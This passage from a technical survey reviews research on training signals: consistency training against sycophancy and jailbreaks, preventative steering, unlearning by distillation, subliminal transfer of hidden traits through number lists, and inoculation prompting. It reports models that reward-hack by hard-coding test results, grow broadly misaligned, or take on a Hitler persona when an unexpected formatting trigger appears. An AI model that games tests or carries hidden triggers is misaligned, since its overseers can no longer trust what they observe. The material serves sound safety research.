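Penalizing particular features also has a weakness. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the layers after the penalized one, so it did not depend on those layers learning to get around the penalty. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present in that layer, probably in features outside the chosen twenty. A new search found more such features, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Similarly, in the two-weight example, half of the unwanted influence moved to a second path.

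### Training a model to ignore a hint

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues came closer to giving both losses the same information. They trained models to respond to a manipulated prompt as they would to the plain version. To test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, they added a user's wrong guess to a multiple-choice question. To test jailbreaks, they wrapped a harmful request in text meant to get around a refusal, such as a request to role-play. In both cases, the target came from the original model's response to the plain prompt.

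For the output loss, the original model writes an answer y to the plain prompt p. Training then makes that answer more probable after the manipulated prompt p′ by minimizing

−log P(y | p′).

The activation loss is

the average of ‖h(p′) − h₀(p)‖²,

where h contains the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Matching the activations at every token had made training unstable. This loss covers only the prompt, so the model never trains on an answer.

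The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy (higher is better) and how often jailbreaks succeeded on the ClearHarm test (lower is better). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided: before | Output loss | Activation loss | Jailbreaks succeeded: before | Output loss | Activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
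| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

The two losses worked about equally well against sycophancy, but the output loss worked far better against jailbreaks in every model. The activation loss was neither too hard to train nor much more effective, though Irpan and colleagues had expected one or the other.

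Some of the output loss's advantage on jailbreaks came from making the model more cautious in general. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73% after output training, down from 98% before training. It answered 95% after activation training. Using both losses gave about the same result as the output loss alone, perhaps because the activation loss had a very small weight.

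The losses also covered different tokens, since one used the whole answer and the other only the end of the prompt. A closer match between activations might have reduced sycophancy further. Overwriting all of Gemma 2 2B's activations on the manipulated prompt with those from the plain prompt made it avoid sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 64% after training with the activation loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model in the comparison, dates from 2025 and ran without written reasoning, so these results don't show how the losses would compare in larger models or in models that reason at length.

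Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out a drawback that both losses may share. A model trained to respond as if the hint were absent also learns not to mention the hint. In their experiments, when a hint still changed the answer, two models trained with the output loss mentioned it less often than the original models did, so readers of their reasoning would have been less likely to notice the hint's influence.

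Their alternative rewards only how often the model follows the hint. Let p be the share of sampled answers that follow it, and p_ref the share that give the same answer when the prompt contains no hint. An answer gets the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where T is 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p_ref is 0.05, following the hint earns −0.21 and not following it earns 0.14. The rest of the text doesn't affect the reward.

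On kinds of hints not used in training, this reward worked as well as the output loss in one model and better in the other. The models mostly kept mentioning the hint, although one mentioned the kind used in training less often. Both signals are behavioral, but they affected unobserved behavior differently because one graded the entire answer and the other graded a single property of it. Imran and colleagues didn't train with the activation loss, so their criticism of it is still a prediction.

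### Steering toward the unwanted trait

Preventative steering is hard to classify by what the loss is computed from. Developers need access to activations to add the steering vector, but the loss is still ordinary cross-entropy on outputs.

It may seem odd to push a model toward the trait that training should avoid. Suppose that s is the amount of the trait that comes from the model's own weights and α is the amount added by the vector, and that the bad training data fit best when the total is 3. The loss is then

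(s + α − 3)².

Without steering, a model that starts at s = 0 ends at s = 3. With α = 3, the total s + α already equals the target of 3, so the gradient is zero and s stays at 0. When the developers remove the vector, the model no longer shows the trait. With α = 5, training lowers s to −2, so after the developers remove the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had at the start.

Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to giving the layer an extra constant term that training can't change. Preventative steering therefore means shifting the network, training it with the usual output loss, and then undoing the shift. The training signal is the same as before, but the model starts from different weights and learns different behavior.

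In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) used the method while teaching a model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more. When preventative steering was strong enough to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting a hallucination vector while the finished model answered questions reduced hallucination equally but lowered accuracy to 37%. On clean data, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their original levels, as the α = 5 case would suggest.

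The method did badly in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a small model to solve math problems and raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With an evil vector at α = 5, accuracy fell to 38%. A likely reason is that the model has to write its own solutions while the vector is active, whereas the other experiments used prewritten training answers.

Steering can also change behavior unintentionally. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination. In one model, the strongest steering reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 72% to 4%, though the hallucination score was still 77%. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, so part of this reduction may just be damage that steering prevented. Steering against sycophancy in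 a Llama model raised the share of successful harmful requests on the same test from 8.2% to 11.9%, although a different test showed a small improvement. Each result comes from one run.

### When an activation loss is an output loss

Preventative steering applies an output loss to a model with altered internals. One might argue that every activation loss is equivalent to such a loss. We can check this by writing the network's output as g(h), where h is the activations of the penalized layer and g is the computation in the later layers.

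The claim is true if any alteration to the network is allowed. Deleting the later layers makes h the output of a shorter network, so any loss on h is an output loss on that network. The same relabeling turns a probe's score into a second output, and it doesn't help us predict what training will do.

The claim is more interesting if the later layers stay. Suppose they are linear, so that the output is Ah for some matrix A, and suppose training changes the activations on some input by δ. A squared penalty on the activations is then ‖δ‖², and a squared penalty on the outputs is ‖Aδ‖². The two are equal for every δ only if A preserves all lengths. (For real networks, roughly the same holds for small changes, with A as the matrix of derivatives of the output.)

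Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the output 2h₁ + 0·h₂. If training moves the activations from (0, 0) to (0, 3), the squared penalty is 9 on the activations and 0 on the output. If it moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the penalty is 1 on the activations and 4 on the output. The activation penalty is larger than the output penalty for changes that the later layers discard, and smaller for changes that they amplify.

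The two losses also differ in which weights they can change. The gradient of an activation loss never reaches the layers after those activations, while the gradient of an output loss does. If the activations match exactly and the later layers haven't changed, the outputs must match too. But the rest of the training can change the later layers and undo some of the penalty's effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze these layers, they could cut misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no increase in incoherent answers.

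Irpan and colleagues checked whether training on one of their losses also reduced the other. In Gemma 3 4B, training on the output loss pushed the activations on the two prompts further apart, and training on the activation loss hardly reduced the output loss. Yet the two trained models avoided sycophancy almost equally often, 74.0% and 73.3% of the time.

Such a hidden difference could still matter if training continues. In the small network, moving the activations from (0, 0) to (0, 3) doesn't change the output while the second weight is 0. If further training raises that weight to 1, the output on that input becomes 3, while a model whose activations had stayed at (0, 0) would still output 0. Of the two losses, only the activation loss would have prevented this. Irpan and colleagues compared their models only right after consistency training, so we can't tell from their results whether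 the two Gemma models would respond differently to more training.

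## Distillation from different starting weights

A study of distillation tests whether models with the same outputs respond differently to more training. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. They can use cross-entropy on text the teacher wrote, or a KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token. Both losses depend only on the student's outputs, and developers can apply them to a student with any starting weights, so distillation is a good way to find out how much the starting weights contribute.

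### Two students of one teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied unlearning, the attempt to remove a skill from a trained model. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone, so it never learned Korean. A perfect unlearning method would make the first model behave like the oracle.

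They then trained two students to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started from the model that could predict Korean, and the other started from random weights. The KL divergence approached zero for both, so both students predicted Korean about as badly as the oracle did. The researchers also ran an arithmetic version with a larger model, where the oracle was trained on addition and subtraction but never on multiplication or division.

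Finally, they trained the oracle and both students on the missing skill for 500 steps, at ten learning rates. The student that had started with the skill recovered it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. This held for Korean and for arithmetic, at every learning rate.

A model with two weights shows how equal outputs can hide such a difference. Let k be the strength of a skill and g a gate between the skill and the output, so that the output is gk. Suppose the first student starts at k = 3 and g = 1, and the oracle's output is 0. Gradient descent on ½(gk)² reduces g at the rate gk² and k at the rate g²k. With small steps, k² − g² therefore stays at 8, and training ends with the gate closed (g = 0) and the skill almost intact (k = √8, or about 2.83). The output now matches the oracle's, so the gradient is zero and more distillation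 would not weaken the skill.

A second student that starts at g = 0 and k = 0.1 also outputs 0. Retraining both students to output 3 initially raises each output at the rate 3(g² + k²), which is 24 for the first student and 0.03 for the second. The first student therefore starts relearning 800 times as fast.

The real students matched the oracle closely but not exactly, so a trace of Korean may also have survived in the first student's probabilities. Because retraining changes the weights, relearning speed is evidence about the internal cause rather than unobserved behavior in the strict sense, like the behavior of the two left-pressing machines after an engineer replaced a part.

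### Unlearning with and without a fresh start

Developers who want to remove a skill usually have no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues tried three existing unlearning methods. Two use losses on outputs, and the third, RMU, uses a loss on activations. When the model processes examples of the unwanted skill, RMU's loss pushes the activations in certain layers toward a random direction.

All three methods suppressed the skill, but retraining quickly restored it. MaxEnt, one of the output losses, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted examples. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but the model still relearned them quickly. When the researchers distilled the unlearned models into students with random weights, relearning became much slower, whether the unlearning loss depended on outputs or on activations. In some cases it was almost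 as slow as in a model that had never been trained on the skill. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where unlearning had also reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%.

The researchers also varied the starting weights by degrees. The student began at

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the list of the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, and β sets the scale of the noise. A higher α erases more of the old model. With the same KL loss throughout, a higher α made relearning slower, but the student then needed more distillation to repair the damage. For Korean, resistance to relearning grew roughly in proportion to the computing power spent.

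The repair was harder in Google's Gemma 2 2B. With α = 0.25, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 49% after distillation, down from 55% originally. With α = 0.6, it was 25%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model, and they expect a company with more data and computing power to do better.

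### A preference for wolves in lists of numbers

Distillation into random weights did not transfer a hidden skill to the student. But when the teacher and student share starting weights, distillation can pass on a trait that isn't visible in the training data. Alex Cloud and coauthors reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Cloud also worked on the unlearning study. A later version of the subliminal learning paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

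Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it, for example, to love cats. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The researchers then fine-tune the student, which is the original model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may answer "cat" much more often than before. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and the trait can be misaligned behavior instead of a taste in animals.

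In Nief and colleagues' own experiments with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, each student trained on 10,000 lists. The effect depended heavily on the rank of the LoRA adapter. The share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to a high of 50.4% at rank 32, but only to a little over 20% at ranks 8 and 256. Some traits, such as a love of dolphins, did not transfer at any rank.

The effect also depended on the prompt. The students were trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which states the model's name and maker. When tested without it, the same rank-32 students named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or poisonous recipes likewise misbehaved more when a question resembled the training data.

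The training signal here is purely behavioral: cross-entropy on lists of numbers. No training example mentions an animal, yet the training changes the model's outputs about animals.

### Why one step cannot point the wrong way

Cloud and coauthors also proved a theorem about students that share the teacher's starting weights. Let both models start at weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own training loss L, which changes its weights by

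Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀),

where ε is the size of the step. The student then takes one small step toward the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. According to the theorem, the student's step never points away from the teacher's, so it cannot raise L to first order.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the proof. List the model's outputs on the student's training inputs, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at θ₀. The teacher's step changes these outputs by about JΔ. If the student's loss is half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its gradient at θ₀ is −JᵀJΔ, and the student's step is

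δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the student's step size. Its inner product with the teacher's step is

Δ·δ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative because it is a squared length times a positive number. Since ∇L(θ₀) = −Δ/ε, the student's step changes the teacher's loss by about

∇L(θ₀)·δ = −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖².

The teacher's loss therefore falls, unless JΔ = 0. In that case the teacher's step made no first-order difference to its outputs on the student's inputs, so the student had nothing to copy.

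The proof relies on the shared starting weights in two places. First, they let the same J describe how both models' outputs respond to their weights, which produces a square. Second, they ensure that the teacher's and student's outputs differ only because of Δ. If the student starts from different weights, its loss also contains every other difference between the two models, and most of its training may go into removing those.

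The two-weight model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how much the starting weights can matter. Suppose the teacher starts at w₁ = w₂ = ½ and learns to give a lower output on (1,0) by reducing w₁ to 0.3. Its students train only on (1,1), where the teacher now outputs 0.8, so their loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 0.8)².

| Student's starting weights | Weights after training | Output on (1,0), before and after |
|---|---|---|
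| w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.5 | w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 0.4 | 0.5, then 0.4 |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.5 | w₁ = 0.15, w₂ = 0.65 | 0, then 0.15 |

The student that shares the teacher's start picks up half of the teacher's change on (1,0) without training on that input. The other student's output on (1,0) changes in the opposite direction, because it must raise its output on (1,1) to reach 0.8. Both fit the training data perfectly, and their loss is the same function of the weights.

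### Learning digits from noise

The theorem covers a single step and gives no minimum for how much the student gains. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps. They used a small network from the original study that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that the teacher's training does not use. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher on only the three extra outputs, using images of random noise.

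Across 100 runs, the students classified digits with an average accuracy of 55%, although none had trained on a digit. Guessing would give 10%. The student's gradient and the gradient of the digit loss had a positive inner product on 78% of the steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075.

To test whether so small an overlap mattered, the researchers removed it from every update in which it was positive. Digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the distillation loss followed almost the same curve. Both groups of students had the same loss, inputs and starting weights, and they matched the teacher's extra outputs equally well, yet only the group with unmodified updates could recognize digits. A loss and a starting point together therefore don't determine unobserved behavior, which also depends on the order and direction of the updates.

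The researchers needed labeled digits to compute what to remove, so this is not a practical defense against an unknown trait. Another defense, a KL penalty that keeps the student's extra outputs near their original values early in training, doesn't need labels, but the students still reached 49% with it.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) worked out how the extra outputs affect the digit outputs. After one step, the change in the student's digit outputs is approximately a matrix of the form MMᵀ times the direction that reduces the teacher's loss. Multiplying by such a matrix can shrink a direction or turn it, but cannot turn it by more than a right angle. The rank of the matrix is at most the number of extra outputs, so a network with few of them transmits less. If M is close to zero, the digit outputs barely change, and the limit on turning guarantees little. Li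 and colleagues use this to explain why the student learns more from noise than from real images, which vary in fewer ways and may hardly affect the parts of the network that matter for digits.

Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee a large effect. In one of Zhang and Chen's experiments, teachers had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals. Students that started from the same weights as their teachers were trained to match only the teachers' digit outputs on pictures of digits. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. A narrow network of the simpler kind picked up 41% of it, and a simulated quantum network picked up 95%. The designs differed in how much of the teacher's change was visible in its digit outputs. Moving the teacher further from the starting weights increased the effect only up to a point. Beyond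 that, the linear approximation became inaccurate and the student learned less.

The weights don't all have to match, either. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the student with fresh random weights before distillation. Students with new hidden layers could still learn digits if the network had enough extra outputs. Students with a different architecture could also learn them if they had the teacher's output layers. But when the researchers replaced the layer that produces the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance.

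Brockers and colleagues explain that matching the extra outputs makes the student's last hidden activations resemble the teacher's. The student's digit layer receives no gradient during distillation, so it can turn those activations into digits only if it already resembles the teacher's. For this small network, the starting weights had to agree mainly in the output layers, so requiring all of them to be shared was stricter than necessary.

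### Students with a different base model

Cloud and coauthors found no transfer between language models that started from different random weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same way on every input, much as adding a steering vector would. A student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. Undoing this shift in the trained student removed more than half of its acquired preference.

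This helps predict which traits will transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make Qwen2.5-7B prefer those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either. It also suggests why the base model matters. A vector for loving cats has a meaningful effect on talk about animals, but its effect on numbers is arbitrary and depends on the model's particular weights. In one test, adding the vector for a trait to OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding instruction.

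*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) supports the same view. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise carries no information about animals, so the extra transfer presumably came from arbitrary features of the weights that the teacher and student shared.

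*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, however, that traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of meaningful questions instead of continuing numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models even through numbers. They compared versions of Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights, that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. Other researchers had released most of these models, but the released versions that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights did not meet that condition. The team therefore trained two replacements and a matching copy of the original.

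The controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in those successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial random weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
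| Different initial random weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the models in the first row have the same weights when distillation begins. Those in the second row started pretraining from the same random numbers, but their weights then diverged. Even in the fourth row, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is far smaller and less reliable without one. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models also came only after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

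Tang and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed and took students from different points in a model's pretraining. The student wrote ordinary text, and the loss compared its probabilities for each next token with the teacher's. Teachers from late in pretraining passed almost none of their preference to a student with only 2,000 steps of pretraining, but they did pass it to later students. A teacher from step 2,000 could already influence late students, so models could pass on a preference earlier in pretraining than they could pick one up.

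When trained on full probabilities like these, students with a different base model from the teacher's did about as well as students with the same one. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is probably because the loss now included the teacher's probability for the word "bear", although the text never mentioned bears. When the loss covered only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from it sharply reduced transfer within one model and nearly eliminated transfer between Pythia-160M and a larger Pythia model. The starting weights apparently matter less when the recorded outputs contain more information about the trait.

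The 2026 papers disagree about what else subliminal learning requires. Nief and colleagues saw no effect when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Blank and colleagues saw none with plain gradient descent, and concluded that language models need an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate. So neither LoRA nor an optimizer like Adam is strictly necessary, though both can determine whether a given experiment finds an effect.

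### Ranking a loss without its starting weights

A loss formula has no fixed place on a spectrum that ranks training signals by how far they constrain unobserved behavior. Training a student with cross-entropy on numbers generated by a teacher can give it the teacher's animal preferences if the two share a base model, but usually has very little effect if they don't. The measure D doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it can't reflect this difference. S can, but a ranking by S would have to list whole procedures, each with its loss, inputs, starting weights and update rule.

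The same starting weights can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. A student that starts from its teacher's original weights takes little compute to train, but it may inherit unwanted traits. A student that starts from the model with the unwanted skill can learn to act as if it lacked the skill, then recover it within a few hundred training steps. Random weights largely avoid both problems but require training the student almost from scratch.

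One can still compare two losses from the same starting weights, as Irpan and colleagues did with their output loss and activation loss, but the result may hold only for that model. Their activation loss prevented far more jailbreaks in Gemma 2 2B than in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models differ in much more than their starting weights, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. Still, a developer who judged the activation loss by its results in Gemma would have overestimated how well it works in Gemini.

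## The same answers under different instructions and stated reasons

In distillation, the same loss led to different behavior when training began from different weights. Changing the text around a graded answer can also change what a model learns, even if the starting weights and the answer stay the same. If developers keep an answer y but change the prompt from x to x′, the cross-entropy loss changes from −log P(y | x) to −log P(y | x′). Both losses are behavioral signals that grade the same tokens, but their gradients differ.

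### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting uses this fact to keep a model from learning an unwanted behavior from its training data. Developers instruct the model to produce that behavior during training, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the technique, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues.

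Wichers and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected result. Some of the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though every training example was a hack. It presumably still learned about code syntax and following instructions from these examples. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

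The wording of the instruction could matter a lot. In a test of sycophancy, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the trained model less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They also used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code. A longer prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention them did not.

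### Why a request can leave less to learn

A model with two adjustable numbers, b and c, shows how this might happen. The log-odds of hacking are b under an ordinary prompt and b + c when the prompt contains an added sentence. The model starts at b = −4, so it hacks about 2% of the time. Every training answer is a hack, and training stops when the log-odds under the training prompt reach 4, where the loss is about 0.018. If every training prompt contains the added sentence, b and c have the same gradient and rise by equal amounts.

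| Sentence added in training | b and c before | b and c after | Hacking afterwards under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | b = −4 | b = 4 | 98% |
| Unrelated sentence | b = −4, c = 0 | b = 0, c = 4 | 50% |
| Request to hack | b = −4, c = 6 | b = −3, c = 7 | 5% |

All three runs use the same answers and end with the same loss. The request works best because it already makes hacking likely, so b has to rise only a little. Tan and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that a prompt that makes the training answers less surprising puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Preventative steering follows the same logic but uses a vector instead of the sentence.

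An unrelated sentence did little in the experiments, so the toy model exaggerates its benefit. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Riché and Warncke attribute part of inoculation's effect to having any fixed prompt during training.

If this explanation is right, prompts that bring out more of the unwanted behavior before training should protect better. In four tests, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how much a prompt brought out the behavior and how well it protected. The small Qwen model didn't fit the pattern, because none of the prompts made it hack before training, yet some protected it well. Those prompts may have made the training answers more probable without making hacks common enough to show up in samples.

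### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and coauthors at Anthropic used reinforcement learning similar to the company's production training. The models learned to hack their coding tasks and became misaligned in other situations too. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since used this technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

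Standard safety training after the hacking was less thorough, eliminating misalignment in chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Rewriting the prompts afterwards didn't work well either. When MacDiarmid and coauthors inserted a statement that hacking was okay into finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on them, the model still became misaligned.

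To find out why, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. They then put the same prompt before general questions. The model gave misaligned responses 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, but only 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself under that prompt. Written reasoning also lowered the rate. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it was 18.4% after training on answers produced without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with their reasoning included. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both advantages, since the models wrote their own answers and reasoned first.

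In the toy model, inoculation leaves c higher than before, so the model hacks 98% of the time if the prompt includes the request again. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar split in two Qwen models, which hacked almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it.

This can be harmful because prompts other than the exact training prompt can also bring the behavior back, and Dubiński and colleagues found some that developers would be unlikely to guess. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the formatting from those 90 examples. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training prompt mostly prevented this, but putting the same sentence in a test prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.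 Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" led the model to call itself Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The model had apparently learned to respond partly to the instruction's wording, regardless of its meaning.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites work by Wong and coauthors in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The 75% to 90% reduction is therefore evidence about one training setup and one set of tests, which could have missed other triggers.

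### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by contrast, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner removed an instruction before training. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing the wrong one. The model hacked 28% of the time. They discarded the hacked solutions, which left 146 honest ones, each with the model's written reasoning. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the system prompt.

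Although every training solution was honest, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Training on honest solutions with the system prompt still in place reduced hacking.

The reasoning traces suggest why. Half mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test before deciding to write the correct program. Such thoughts were an expected response to the system prompt's instruction, so without the prompt the model had to learn to bring them up on its own.

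The labels were perfect for the solutions, but the cross-entropy loss also covered the reasoning. Someone who holds that every signal is a loss on observables can therefore easily explain the result by saying that training made the model more likely to write about passing tests, and that the model acted in line with what it wrote. Training on the solutions alone would have tested this explanation, but the researchers hadn't tried it.

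The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Because the effect passed between different models, subliminal learning that depends on shared weights can't fully explain it.

In the comments, Turner took the result as support for the view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to an answer, as well as the answer. Another commenter argued that training on written reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but that the gradient raises the probability of the tokens in whatever way is easiest, which needn't strengthen the computation that originally produced them. The experiment tested written reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about hidden computations.

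Azarbal and coauthors later turned the method into a defense called recontextualization. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The model learns to behave well even when the instructions allow misbehavior.

### Reactions to a late bus

Developers often give a language model a certain character by training it on examples of what that character would say. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, asked whether such examples teach more than a way of talking. They relied on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. In Beck's model, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, ways of coping, memories and explanations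 of events.

The study used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The training prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counselor. The events and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word naming the belief. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each belief in ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights.

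The models answered a questionnaire in which each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. A model's choice was the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. The main analysis covered 60 items on topics absent from the training questions, such as coping and memory. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training on a belief raised its share by 14 to 24 percentage points, to between 31% and 41%.

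Training changed more than the tone of the models' replies. When a model chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as its trained belief, it chose that exact belief 46% to 52% of the time, against the 33% expected if only tone mattered. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

As with inoculation, the same sentences had different effects in different contexts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were thoughts attributed to someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The loss on held-out examples fell by similar amounts in all three cases, so the model learned to predict the sentences about equally well.

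The researchers then repeated the questionnaire without the counseling prompt, using either no system prompt or "You are a helpful assistant." Each model kept between 44% and 88% of its shift from the counseling setting. A shift of 20 points would shrink to between 9 and 18, which is still a large effect in a role that training never used.

Training also affected choices on unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice factual questions and compared models trained on "incapable" with models trained on "capable", using questions that both answered correctly without the extra option. The "incapable" models gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" models did. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely than those trained on "worthy" to state a need of their own. The researchers had predicted both effects, and both appeared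 in all five sets of adapters they tested. Several other behaviors followed only the general tone of the beliefs, and one changed in the opposite direction from the prediction.

For comparison, the researchers stated the belief in the prompt of an untrained model. The best of five such prompts shifted questionnaire choices by 7 to 21 points. On four behavioral tasks in four models, at least one prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where only training made the model say "I don't know" more or stop trying after being told it was wrong. Most of these models could therefore already act out the belief and its consequences when a prompt stated it, and training made them do so without the prompt.

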